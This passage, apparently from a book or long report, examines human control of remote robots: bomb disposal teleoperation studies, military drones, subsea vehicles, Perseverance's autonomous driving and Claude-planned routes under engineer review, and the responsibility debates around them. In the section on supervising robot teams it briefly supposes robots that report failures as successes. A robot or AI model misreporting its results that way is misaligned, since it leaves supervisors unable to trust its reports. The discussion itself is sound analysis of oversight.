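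Each person operated a two-armed robot alone, from a room where they could not see it directly. Each arm had seven joints and a three-fingered hand. They used four control methods:

- **Imitation arms with cameras.** The operator moved a scaled copy of the robot's arms, and the robot copied each movement at once. The screen showed pictures from four cameras.
- **Imitation arms with a 3D view.** The control was the same, but the screen also showed a three-dimensional scan of the scene.
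- **Dragging.** The operator dragged a virtual hand to the desired position on the screen. The computer planned the movement and showed it as an animation, and the robot carried it out only if the operator approved.
- **Assisted planning.** The computer also proposed where the hands should go, one step at a time.

For assisted planning, the researchers used a program called C-LEARN, which can learn a task from a single human demonstration. It stores the task as a series of key positions, defined in relation to the objects involved. When the operator pressed a button, the computer worked out the next key position from the objects' current positions, planned a movement to it and showed the movement as an animation. The operator could replay the animation, approve the movement, or reject it and drag the hand instead. After dragging the hand, the operator could return to the suggestions as long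 as the order of the steps had not changed.

This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The operator could still veto every step but no longer had to work out the movement.

The participants did three tasks. In the first, they put a cylinder into a container with one arm. In the second, they held a box steady with one hand while pulling a cylinder out of it with the other. In the third, they opened a cabinet by a rope handle, reached inside and pressed a button to turn on a light. Each of the 12 participants did every task twice with each of the four methods, for a total of 288 runs. The study took two days per person, including training, and the researchers varied the order of the methods.

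The table compares assisted planning with the other three methods. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Against imitation arms with cameras | Against imitation arms with 3D view | Against dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No significant difference | No significant difference | Faster (p < 0.0001) |
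| Target moved by accident | Less often (p = 0.0043) | Less often (p = 0.0188) | No significant difference |
| Collisions with the target | Fewer (p = 0.0001) | Fewer (p = 0.0001) | Fewer (p = 0.0006) |
| Repeated grasps | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.0423) |
| Total workload | Lower (p = 0.0307 or less) | Lower (p = 0.0001 or less) | Lower (p < 0.0001) |

Participants rated their own workload, and the p-values in the workload row cover both groups. The collision figures come from the paper's supplement. The main text gives larger p-values, up to 0.0478, which the supplement lists for collisions with other objects. The reduction is significant either way, but the size of the benefit is harder to judge because the text doesn't include how many collisions each method prevented or how many seconds it saved.

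Earlier studies had generally found that help from a robot made work more accurate but slower, and dragging followed that pattern. Assisted planning apparently did not. On the first two tasks, its average time was between those of the two versions with imitation arms, and on the cabinet task it was slightly slower than both. The study had only 12 participants, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the times were equal, although any large difference would probably have been detected.

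Operators were slower with the 3D view by itself and not significantly more accurate, although they described it as very informative. Pérez-D'Arpino and her colleagues thought adjusting the view while holding the imitation arms was too awkward. More information about a remote site evidently helps only if the operator has a hand and some attention free to use it.

Operators' backgrounds mattered most when they had to drag the virtual hands. The bomb disposal group took about 1.7 times as long as the former competitors, who knew this type of software. With assisted planning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues called this a "performance equalizer", which could be valuable in an emergency that brings together experts from different fields.

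### What the experiment left out

Bomb disposal technicians normally use switches and joysticks, but the researchers replaced these with imitation arms because switches are impractical for controlling 14 joints. Imitation arms are quick and intuitive, so in this respect the comparison was harder on assisted planning than fieldwork would be, and matching their speed was an achievement.

The conditions otherwise favoured C-LEARN, because it had learned the tasks beforehand and the objects stayed in the same places between trials. A bomber chooses both the object and its surroundings, and might add a wire that no demonstration included. The computer could still help the robot approach the device then, but its suggestions for handling the device would be much less reliable.

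The researchers also did not test how well people notice a bad suggestion. The animation shows the robot against the same measurements the computer used to plan the movement, so if the sensors place a handle 3 cm too far to the left, the planned grasp will look correct in the animation but miss the real handle. An operator who also checks the camera pictures may notice the error, but one who has just approved 20 good suggestions in a row may approve the movement without checking them.

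Onnasch's meta-analysis suggests this danger is real, since recovery from failures seemed to suffer most when computers chose the actions. Assisted planning keeps a person involved in that choice, but this would protect less if operators approved plans out of habit. The MIT study didn't measure recovery from failures or what operators knew about the scene, so it can't settle the question.

The bomb disposal group did not clearly prefer the new method either. In the final overall ranking, they placed assisted planning about level with the imitation arms and 3D view. Anderson and Mun's *Technology Trust* describes early interviews with EOD technicians that suggest a wider reluctance. The technicians wanted simple equipment with only the features a mission needed, trusted what they or their teams had used, and turned down new systems in favour of older ones. This caution is reasonable, since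 a robot's mistake could harm them. But it also means that a safer method might spread slowly, because technicians cannot gain experience with equipment they refuse to use.

### British robots, robot dogs and drones

The robots Britain has been buying rely on improved direct control. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, from the defence ministry's purchasing organisation, DE&S, describes a £32 million project for 50 T4 robots from the American company L3Harris. The T4 has high-definition cameras and gives the operator's hand a sense of force, as Goertz's arms did in the 1940s.

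L3Harris has also built a two-armed robot with money from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research body. Its operator controls the arms directly and feels the forces on them. L3Harris (2025) reports that its control system cut both workload and task time by 20%, based on a study with the US Army Research Laboratory and further data. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but they suggest that better controls can provide some of the benefits of assisted planning without teaching the robot each task.

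In a four-day trial that the ministry announced in February 2025, Dstl tested more highly automated machines. According to the announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*, robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors at them. Drones used AI to identify threats and watch for people inside the safety cordon. *Dogs of war*, in the British Army's magazine Soldier, adds that one of the robots was Spot, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics, which carried a disruptor to the device and fired projectiles or jets of fluid. Forces News' *Detect, identify, destroy* reports that the scenarios were simulated and that bomb disposal experts gave feedback on the spot.

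Neither the ministry nor the magazine stated who authorised the shots. The ministry used the word "autonomously" only for the doors, and said it aimed to have robots perform more tasks remotely and to reduce the burden on the operator. A person probably gave each command to fire, as with the Wheelbarrow, and the headlines about robot dogs defusing bombs are not evidence that the dogs decided when to shoot.

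*Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay from NATO's bomb disposal centre, EOD COE, predicts that AI will suggest what a device might contain, but argues that operators should keep the final decision so that they do not miss rare or worst-case possibilities. It also warns that too much trust in AI could make operators complacent, and recommends that they keep their manual skills, much as Bainbridge had. The essay is a personal opinion and sets no rule for NATO forces. Even a firm rule would cover only part of the problem, because if software identifies the bomb and recommends where to aim, an operator can authorise the shot without judging the device.

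Britain's next trial divided the work more clearly. *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*, a 2026 government announcement, describes how Dstl and 33 Engineer Regiment scattered dozens of replica mines and other munitions around the regiment's base in Essex. Over several weeks, small drones flew over them and sent sensor readings to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the munitions. The AI analysed information but did not fire anything, and the plan is for bomb disposal experts to deal with what the operators find.

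A mistake in that analysis can still be dangerous, particularly if the software misses a mine. If it finds each mine with a probability of 95% and there are 40 in a field, the chance of finding them all is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

assuming that each detection is independent. On average two mines would remain, and a map with 38 marks gives no hint of them. The announcement includes no detection rate. It does report that the team could quickly retrain the software to recognise new kinds of munition, which matters because, as in Iraq, the devices keep changing. Dstl planned further trials before the Army buys anything.

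### Pilots on shore

Offshore companies have a different reason to change how they use robots, because an ROV normally needs a ship with a crew as well as pilots. Satellite links and cables to offshore platforms have let some companies move the pilots ashore. Oceaneering, which runs a large fleet of ROVs, has a control centre in Stavanger, Norway. The survey company Fugro has gone further with small uncrewed vessels that carry an electric ROV, and people on land control both.

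The satellite brings back some of the delay that the ROV's cable had eliminated. A satellite that stays above the same point on the equator orbits at a height h of about 35,800 km. A command has to go up and down, and so does the picture that shows the result. If c is the speed of light, the delay is at least

T = 4h / c

or about 0.48 seconds, long enough to make many operators move and wait. For a satellite 550 km up, the same formula gives about 7 milliseconds, although relays and video processing add to this. Low satellites therefore make it much easier to steer by hand from land.

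Assistance is more useful when the link is slower. A pilot can tell the vehicle to hold its position or move its gripper to a handle, and a computer offshore makes the quick corrections. The vehicle needs some automatic behaviour in any case, because the link may fail while the gripper is holding a valve. Someone has to decide in advance whether the vehicle should then keep still, let go or back away.

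Moving the pilot ashore does not by itself give the robot more decisions to make, because a pilot in Stavanger who moves the arm joint by joint has the same authority as one on a ship. This helps explain how remote centres can spread while most subsea deployments still use teleoperation. The pilot's awareness may change more than the pilot's authority. Specialists can join a dive without going to sea, forming a group like the one in Jason's control van, but everyone in the room depends on the same link and cannot look over the side of the ship.

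Other companies have tried to do without the ship by leaving a vehicle on the seabed. These resident vehicles stay near the wells in a dock that charges their batteries and connects them to people on land. The Norwegian energy company Equinor hired the Italian contractor Saipem to provide one, called Hydrone-R, for its Njord field. It can work with or without a cable.

If a valve 2 km from the dock gives a strange reading, a vehicle travelling at 1 metre per second can reach it in 33 minutes, while a ship 100 km away would need more than five hours at 10 knots. The dock also affects how much the operator can decide. The pilot can watch live video and steer while the vehicle is on a cable, but once it leaves without one, the operator may be limited to short sound messages, as with Autosub.

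Long stays underwater also make maintenance harder. Engineers found the badly crimped joints in Autosub3 because they could take it apart between missions. A vehicle that stays on the seabed for months gets fewer inspections, so its operator has to rely more on the vehicle's own fault reports.

Shore control and resident vehicles could in principle allow one person to look after several robots, but a pilot who is steering an arm by hand can handle only one. Assisted planning would not raise that number much if every step needed approval. If each robot worked for 30 seconds and then needed 15 seconds of attention, one person could handle at most three such robots.

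### Mines under water

Navies have a stronger reason to remove the cable, since they want to keep people far from mines. They already use ordinary ROVs for some of this work. DVIDS, the American military's media service, reports that the Marine Corps adopted a commercial vehicle for underwater bomb disposal. Learning its basic operation takes about four days, compared with seven or eight weeks for other systems, but judging an explosive device still requires the much longer EOD training.

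In September 2023, Greensea IQ demonstrated a cable-free underwater vehicle off San Diego for the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. According to MarineLink's *Greensea IQ Demos Autonomous Explosive Ordnance Disposal Mission* (2023), the company added batteries and an acoustic modem to a small commercial ROV. Over several days in the open ocean, the vehicle searched for threats by itself and communicated with its operators by sound.

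Greensea IQ described this as having a human "on the loop". The phrase usually means that a person watches a machine and can intervene, whereas a human "in the loop" has to approve each action before it happens. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, "on the loop" is roughly level 6 and "in the loop" is roughly level 5.

The operator's ability to intervene depends on the acoustic link. A signal takes only about 4 seconds to travel 3 km and back, but pictures take longer to send. At a tenth of the capacity that Brooks and Sheridan assumed for an acoustic link, even a coarse grey picture would take over 20 seconds. If the vehicle briefly reports that it has found a mine and continues after ten seconds unless the operator objects, the operator would have to judge the software's conclusion without seeing the picture.

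For a search this may not matter, because a wrong label wastes time and somebody can check it later, but destroying the object is irreversible. The published account of the San Diego demonstration mentions searching but no shot or explosion, so it isn't evidence that anyone has trusted such a vehicle to destroy a mine on its own. MarineLink reports that the Navy received the prototype for further evaluation.

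Under the plans that Malatesta presented in 2021, the Navy would extend the range of human control before increasing autonomy. The first version has automated controls and sensors for underwater EOD vehicles. The next adds longer-range communication and "command actuation", which apparently means that a person sends the order to set off the charge. The version after that adds automatic target recognition and greater autonomy.

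## 2021 to 2026: Mars rovers that plan most of their driving

NASA's Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, was the first Mars rover to plan its own route for most of the distance it drove. Earlier rovers had mostly been too slow at analysing images to do this, so Perseverance carries a second computer for image analysis.

### Planning while moving

The second computer has the same kind of processor as Curiosity's, plus a chip that speeds up comparing pictures. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the three earlier rovers paused for about two minutes at each step when using AutoNav. Perseverance usually pauses only when it has to steer. It analyses the ground ahead while it crosses ground it has already checked, which the team calls "thinking while driving".

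Perseverance takes about one pair of pictures per metre, and at its top speed of 4.2 cm per second it covers a metre in 24 seconds. A computer that needed two minutes to process each pair would keep the rover standing still for 96 seconds per metre, even if it could process pictures while the rover drove. The rover's wheel motors now limit its speed more than its computers do.

In March and April 2022 the mission used this ability to reach an ancient river delta. The rover drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, farther than it had driven in its first 13 months, and AutoNav planned 94.8% of that distance. Human planners typically chose the path for no more than the first 30 metres, where recent pictures gave them a good view. On earlier rovers, people had planned most of the driving.

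### What the 90% figure measures

Verma and colleagues reported that AutoNav accounted for 88% of Perseverance's first 17.7 km of driving. By October 2026, its share of the total had risen to more than 90%. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) compares this with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. Both Perseverance figures include all the distance over which AutoNav evaluated the terrain, including some where the rover did not choose its own path.

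Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, divide the driving up to 11 December 2025 by mode.

| Mode | Distance | Share | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover finds a path around obstacles | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 93 m per hour |
| The rover follows the path from Earth but stops for obstacles | 257 m | 0.6% | 91 m per hour |
| The rover follows the path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82 m per hour |

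Their text also says that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously. That figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but still followed the path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is the better measure of operator authority because it counts the distance over which the rover could change the route.

Spirit and Opportunity drove more slowly when they found their own path, but Perseverance was slightly faster on average. Human planners may, however, have plotted the routes over more difficult ground themselves.

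On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, 403 of them in the mode that avoids obstacles. On 11 October 2026 its total reached 45.22 km, passing Opportunity's record of 45.16 km for driving on another world. Perseverance covered that distance in five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity.

### Decisions that stay on Earth

Planners still choose the general route, mostly from pictures taken from orbit. In 2022 they could send the rover 2.4 km straight through a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, or 4.8 km around it. They expected AutoNav to cover 200 to 250 metres per sol on the detour but often less than 50 on the direct route. At those rates, the detour would take at most 24 sols and the direct route about 48, so they chose the detour. AutoNav's high share of the driving therefore depended partly on people choosing ground that suited it.

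Planners set waypoints along the route, normally up to about 120 metres apart, and draw keep-out zones that the rover must not enter. The rover works out how to get from one waypoint to the next. AutoNav still detects hazards only by their shape, so people have to mark possible sand traps. They also mark objects the rover should not run over, such as sample tubes.

Engineers also set AutoNav's safety limits. At first it would not climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test version of Curiosity had performed in pure sand. Between 20 March and 24 May 2024, steep slopes and closely spaced rocks kept the team from using AutoNav at all. A working group then relaxed several limits after simulations, and the rover later used AutoNav on slopes of more than 20 degrees.

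Some of the changes required new software, which the rover began using in August 2025. The engineers had not finished testing it because they had removed motors from their test rover for another experiment. They kept the untested driving functions switched off on Mars until they could complete the tests. DART's engineers, by contrast, had launched with a late change that they had not tested properly.

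Human planners can misjudge the ground too. In autumn 2024 they sent the rover up a slope that looked like ground it had crossed before. The soil was much looser than they expected, and the rover slipped so much that several drives ended early. They eventually got it up over a rockier part of the hill.

Soon afterwards the rover reached ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track and kept failing. One 75-metre stretch caused 42% of all such failures up to December 2025. The rover could not override its own rule to stop after repeated failures, so the planners switched the rule off and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They judged this safe because the ground was firm and the rover's design let it free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress.

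### Planning for a rover in an unknown place

The team sometimes had to plan a drive before learning how the previous one had ended. During the 2022 campaign, it solved this by resending the old list of waypoints with new ones added at the end. The rover stored the number of the leg it was driving, so it could skip the legs it had completed and continue. It covered 699.9 metres over three sols this way, although the humans never knew "exactly what had happened on the previous sol" when they planned the next one, according to Rankin and colleagues.

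The planners still controlled the destination, but they could no longer adapt the route to what the rover had just found. The rover's estimate of its own position also became less certain as it drove. In simplified form, it could pass between two keep-out zones only if

w > b + 2u

where w is the width of the gap, b is the width the rover needs and u is the uncertainty in its position. If the gap is 20 metres wide and the rover needs 3 metres, u has to be less than 8.5 metres.

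One drive in 2022 ended for this reason. Planners had blocked off two craters with a narrow corridor between them. After about 470 metres of driving under that plan, the rover could not rule out entering one of the blocked zones, so it stopped, as the planners had expected. People then had to find its position by comparing its pictures with an orbital map.

Perseverance first used a method for finding its own position on 2 February 2026. After a drive of 159 metres, it took five pairs of pictures, converted them into a view from above and matched them to an orbital map stored on board. The calculation ran on a commercial processor that NASA had installed to work with the mission's helicopter. The processor's memory had become faulty, so the rover repeated the calculation and accepted the result only if two runs agreed, normally to within 10 cm. The first attempt failed and the next two gave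 identical answers. Repeating the calculation can catch random memory errors but not an error in the map, which would affect every run in the same way.

### A schedule that changes during the day

Until October 2023, Perseverance started its activities at times set by people on Earth. Planners could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how quickly a motor would warm up, so they left generous margins, and the rover often sat idle. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that software called On Board Planner took over the timing on 5 October 2023.

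The team on Earth still supplies the activities and their limits. The software fits them into the day, along with the heating they need and the rover's sleep periods, which save energy. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends earlier or later than expected. If a drive planned for two hours finishes in 90 minutes, the rover can start warming an instrument at once instead of waiting for a fixed time. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the software revises the schedule 16 times a day on average. To save computing time, the software doesn't move an activity it has already placed, so the order in which it considers activities can affect the schedule.

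People can also list optional activities, which run only if enough energy and time are left. The talk *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) cites an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96% of the optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the planned activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the overall gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

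The Spirit and Opportunity team approved an exact schedule before sending it. Perseverance's team approves the activities and limits, then learns afterwards which schedule the rover followed. JPL prepared for this loss of detail with testing that began two years before the handover and included three short trials on Mars. More than 150 staff also took a training course of over ten hours. By September 2025 no fault had forced the mission to return to fixed times. The planner's record is much longer than Remote Agent's 35 hours, but its job is narrower because it arranges activities that people have chosen.

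Perseverance also automates a small scientific decision. Its PIXL instrument, which uses X-rays to measure a rock's composition, spends longer on points that match criteria set in advance, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The extra time gives better data on those points but can't show whether PIXL passed over something more interesting.

### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

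In December 2025, engineers at JPL handed over a decision that Perseverance's planners had kept, the choice of waypoints. They gave it to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by the company Anthropic, which can analyse pictures as well as text. The model ran on Earth, so people could inspect its plan before the rover acted on it. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together describe these steps:

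1. The engineers supplied high-resolution orbital pictures, data on the slope of the ground, and information from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in the pictures.
3. It built a route from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands in a special language for Mars rovers.
4. It criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
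5. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
6. They reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent the commands to Mars.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours. The rover still evaluated possible paths itself on the way to each waypoint, so Claude did not steer it around individual rocks.

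The most informative change came at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, where the reviewers divided the route more finely than Claude had. According to Anthropic's account, they had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen and that showed the ripples more clearly. JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners may be true of the orbital pictures, but it is not true of the ground-level ones.

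### What a reviewer needs to see

Orbital maps of Mars typically show 30 to 60 cm of ground per pixel, so a dangerous rock may occupy a single pixel. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that in an earlier boulder field, the rover had met hazards that satellite pictures did not show. A human or AI planner that relies on orbital images alone can avoid such hazards only by luck.

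Claude reviewed its own route using the same pictures, so its criticism could not supply the missing information. The simulation can reveal a faulty command or a slope that is too steep, but not a hazard that is absent from its model of the ground.

A reviewer with the same pictures would still be useful, for example by noticing a route that crosses a visible boulder field. Let h be the share of hazards that the orbital pictures don't show, and e the share of visible hazards that a planner or reviewer overlooks. If their oversights are independent, the share that gets past both is

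h + (1 − h) × e²

Suppose there are 100 hazards, 10 of them do not appear in the pictures, and each person or program misses one in ten of the hazards it could see. The planner misses 19. A reviewer with the same pictures catches about 8 of these, leaving about 11, and even a perfect reviewer would still miss the 10 that do not appear. A reviewer with ground-level pictures showing every hazard would leave only about 2.

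The numbers are invented. Real ground-level pictures also have limits, because they are clearest near the rover and rocks or hills can hide the ground beyond. Over the rest of a drive, AutoNav provides another independent check because it uses close-up views of the ground. But software that recognises hazards by shape is less reliable on sand, so human review was particularly valuable at the ripples.

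Nobody drove Claude's original route, so the correction may not have prevented an accident. During the 2022 campaign, AutoNav had either avoided ripples or crossed them with little slip. Two successful drives are also weak evidence of how often such a planner would make a serious mistake, especially since people had corrected the route and the rover could avoid obstacles. They do show that the model could produce a usable route that needed few changes.

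According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. That would help JPL's robotic operations team, which lost 25 people, more than half its members, between September 2024 and December 2025. Maimone and colleagues attribute the departures to causes such as layoffs, budget cuts and new jobs, not to automation. The smaller team could also be tempted to save time on the review, however, and if its members stop planning routes themselves, they may gradually lose the skill to judge them, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

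The engineers approved and sent the commands, so they remained responsible for the drives, just as they were for routes they planned themselves. This division of work, in which an AI system drafts and a person approves, is now common with AI agents.

### Route planning later in 2026

Public accounts from 2026 give little sign that planning with Claude became routine. In August, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare the rover's routes. When JPL announced the distance record in October, it still said that planners on Earth selected the waypoints. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review from the same month, uses the December drives as its example of Claude-assisted planning.

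Other researchers were working on AutoNav's difficulty with sand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes tests on Earth with a rover that had the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. A program trained to recognise hazards by their appearance added the ones it found to AutoNav's map, which made the rover less likely to choose a path through them. The program ran on a separate graphics processor because the test rover's computer was not powerful enough. If engineers can fit the program into a rover's own computers, it could mark some of the sand traps that planners now mark by hand.

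### Astronauts in command of a robot team

Future crews could avoid most of the delay by controlling robots from orbit around Mars. From a height of 400 km, a signal would take less than three thousandths of a second to reach the ground and return, plus any time for relays and processing. The German and European space agencies, DLR and ESA, tested this approach in the Surface Avatar experiments, in which astronauts on the International Space Station commanded robots in an imitation Martian landscape at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich.

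In an earlier experiment, SUPVIS Justin, astronauts had selected tasks for a humanoid robot, Rollin' Justin, which planned and carried them out. Surface Avatar added more robots and what its designers call scalable autonomy. As Albu-Schäffer, Leidner and colleagues describe it, the astronaut could control a robot directly, share control with it, or delegate a whole task and supervise. The astronaut, not the computer, decided when to switch.

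An organiser quoted in *Teleoperation from space* (Malewar, 2023) said the team wanted to learn which control mode astronauts would choose, and whether an astronaut could stay aware of the situation while viewing it through several robots.

In July 2023 the astronaut Frank Rubio commanded a robotic arm on a mock lander, a four-wheeled rover with two arms, and the robot Rollin' Justin. His main job was to unload a seismometer and put it on the ground. According to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*, he mostly gave orders by pointing and clicking, and took direct control when necessary with a force-feedback hand controller. DLR (2023) reports that he completed all the tasks in the two-hour session. In experiments the following year, several robots handled soil probes.

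Jonny Kim ran the fourth and last session on 24 July 2025 with four robots. ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025) describes how he used two of them to collect scattered sample containers and bring them to a lander. Spot, a four-legged robot, found its own way across the terrain, while Kim guided Rollin' Justin with a mix of direct control and preset commands. The organisers also staged a failure in which another four-legged robot, Bert, was "injured", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ISS robot teaming 'Surface Avatar' test successfully concludes* (2025).

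The display's design came from strategy games, with an overhead map, camera views and a list of commands. Rute Luz, the ESA engineer who led the design, told ESA that having two robots move at the same time had once been "our dream". Moving two robots at once became possible because Spot could work without constant attention and the astronaut could switch quickly between views.

The sessions showed that one person in orbit could run a small team of robots and complete realistic jobs. They are less informative about whether the astronauts knew what every robot was doing. Each astronaut worked in a landscape the organisers had prepared, with staff nearby who could have dealt with an accident, and could have completed a task without following every robot. While Kim was steering Justin, he could not study Spot's pictures as carefully, so he relied on Spot to detect when it needed help.

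*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* mentions an AI assistant, NealAI, that helps astronauts supervise a team of robots on the ground. Such an assistant could point out a robot in trouble that the astronaut had overlooked. But if it worked only from the robots' reports, it would miss any failure that a robot reported as a success.

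## 2004 to 2026: who answers when a remote robot does harm

In most of the failures described so far, a machine was lost but nobody died, and the inquiries mainly aimed to prevent a repeat. When a robot injures or kills someone, courts, employers and the public also want to know whom to blame. Three accounts of how automation affects the answer have been influential. According to one, nobody will fairly be to blame, and according to another, the wrong person will be blamed. The third sets conditions under which someone can properly answer for what a machine does.

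### The responsibility gap

The manufacturer or operator of a machine has traditionally been responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine this tradition. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, how such a machine will behave, neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either stop using these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

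If Brooks's valve program from the 1970s stopped too early because its force threshold was too low, the person who chose the threshold could have set it higher. A neural network trained on thousands of recordings might mistake a jammed valve for an open one, but no engineer would have written the rule behind that mistake, and the operator could not know in advance which valve it would misjudge.

Critics can reply that engineers know the network will make mistakes, even if they can't predict a particular one. Engineers can measure how often it is wrong, and the oil company can decide whether to accept that error rate on a working well and answer for that decision. The law can also make the company pay for the damage without proof that anyone was careless, as many countries do with the owners of dangerous animals.

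This reply deals better with compensation than with blame. If the company tested the network carefully and took a reasonable risk, it may owe compensation even though nobody did anything wrong. Philosophers have since distinguished several gaps that Matthias's term "responsibility gap" can cover. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or no way for the public to get an explanation from the officials in charge. An inquiry can close one of these gaps without closing the others.

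Remote robots have provided few tests of Matthias's argument, because people wrote most of the robots' rules by hand. Claude, which planned Perseverance's route in December 2025, is a learning system, but engineers checked and approved its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a broader version of the argument, in which people become less responsible as machines become more complex and harder to control or interrupt. DART is a counterexample, because its mishap board traced the collision to decisions by designers and managers even though nobody could command the spacecraft in flight. The Autosub2 inquiry did leave a gap, but only because the board could not examine the vehicle under the ice.

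### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She argued that people may wrongly blame a human who had only limited control over the system. She called this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

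On 25 April 2006, a remotely piloted Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had frozen, so he transferred control to a second console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. The lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine's fuel, and its position cut the fuel off. Brooks and Sheridan had designed SUPERMAN's takeover state to prevent this kind of mismatch, but on the drone, preventing it depended on the pilot following a checklist that said to match the levers first.

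The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, listed the pilot's failure to use the checklist as the first cause. It also cited the absence of an instructor who should have been present, repeated and unresolved console failures, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by the agency.

A self-driving car is a clearer case, though its supervisor sat inside it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez,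 who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez arguably deserved some of the blame. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. An operator with little to do may still be the last person able to prevent a death, and the decision to prosecute the operator does not prove that the blame was misplaced. Elish's concept applies only to blame that exceeds the operator's real control, so applying it requires establishing how much control the operator had.

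But a driver needs attention as well as a brake pedal to have real control, and attention fades when little happens, as Bainbridge had warned. A company whose safety case relies on drivers staying attentive for hours shares responsibility when their attention lapses. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of its drivers. Investigators found several parties responsible, but the criminal case ended with one conviction.

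### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control" around 2013, without agreeing on what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons.

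Their definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a diver swims up to a robot arm turning a valve, the operator would want the arm to stop. An arm that keeps turning fails this condition, even if it follows its program. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

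Neither condition requires a person to be operating the controls. A Perseverance planner who marks the sand traps and understands AutoNav's limits can satisfy both, even if nobody watches the drive. The Predator pilot was operating the controls, but after the switch the lever did something he did not intend, so the aircraft stopped responding to his reasons.

The Uber car failed the tracking condition because it did not brake when everyone involved would have wanted it to. Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez could see the road but may have known little about the software's trouble classifying pedestrians, and the engineers who knew the software were not in the car. When knowledge is divided this way, a company can employ many competent people without any of them meeting the tracing condition.

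The main difficulty with the definition is deciding whose reasons are relevant. A company may want its test car to brake less often for a smoother ride, while a pedestrian wants it to brake whenever there is doubt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that moral reasons come first, but then people have to settle a moral disagreement before they can tell whether the machine is under control. The definition also doesn't specify how well a system must track reasons or how much a person must understand. It is useful for finding out what went wrong, but a court would need a more exact definition.

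### The Dallas police robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas, Texas, and took cover inside a college building. Negotiations failed. Johnson was still armed and said he had planted bombs. The police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for a plan that would not expose them to more gunfire. They attached about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb disposal robot, drove it to the other side of a wall from Johnson, and set off the charge early the next morning, killing him. It was widely reported as the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

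Controlling the robot was as simple as firing a disruptor at a bomb. An officer steered it, people decided when to detonate the charge, and software made none of the decisions. Brown, who had approved the plan, defended it in public and said he would do it again. In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers involved.

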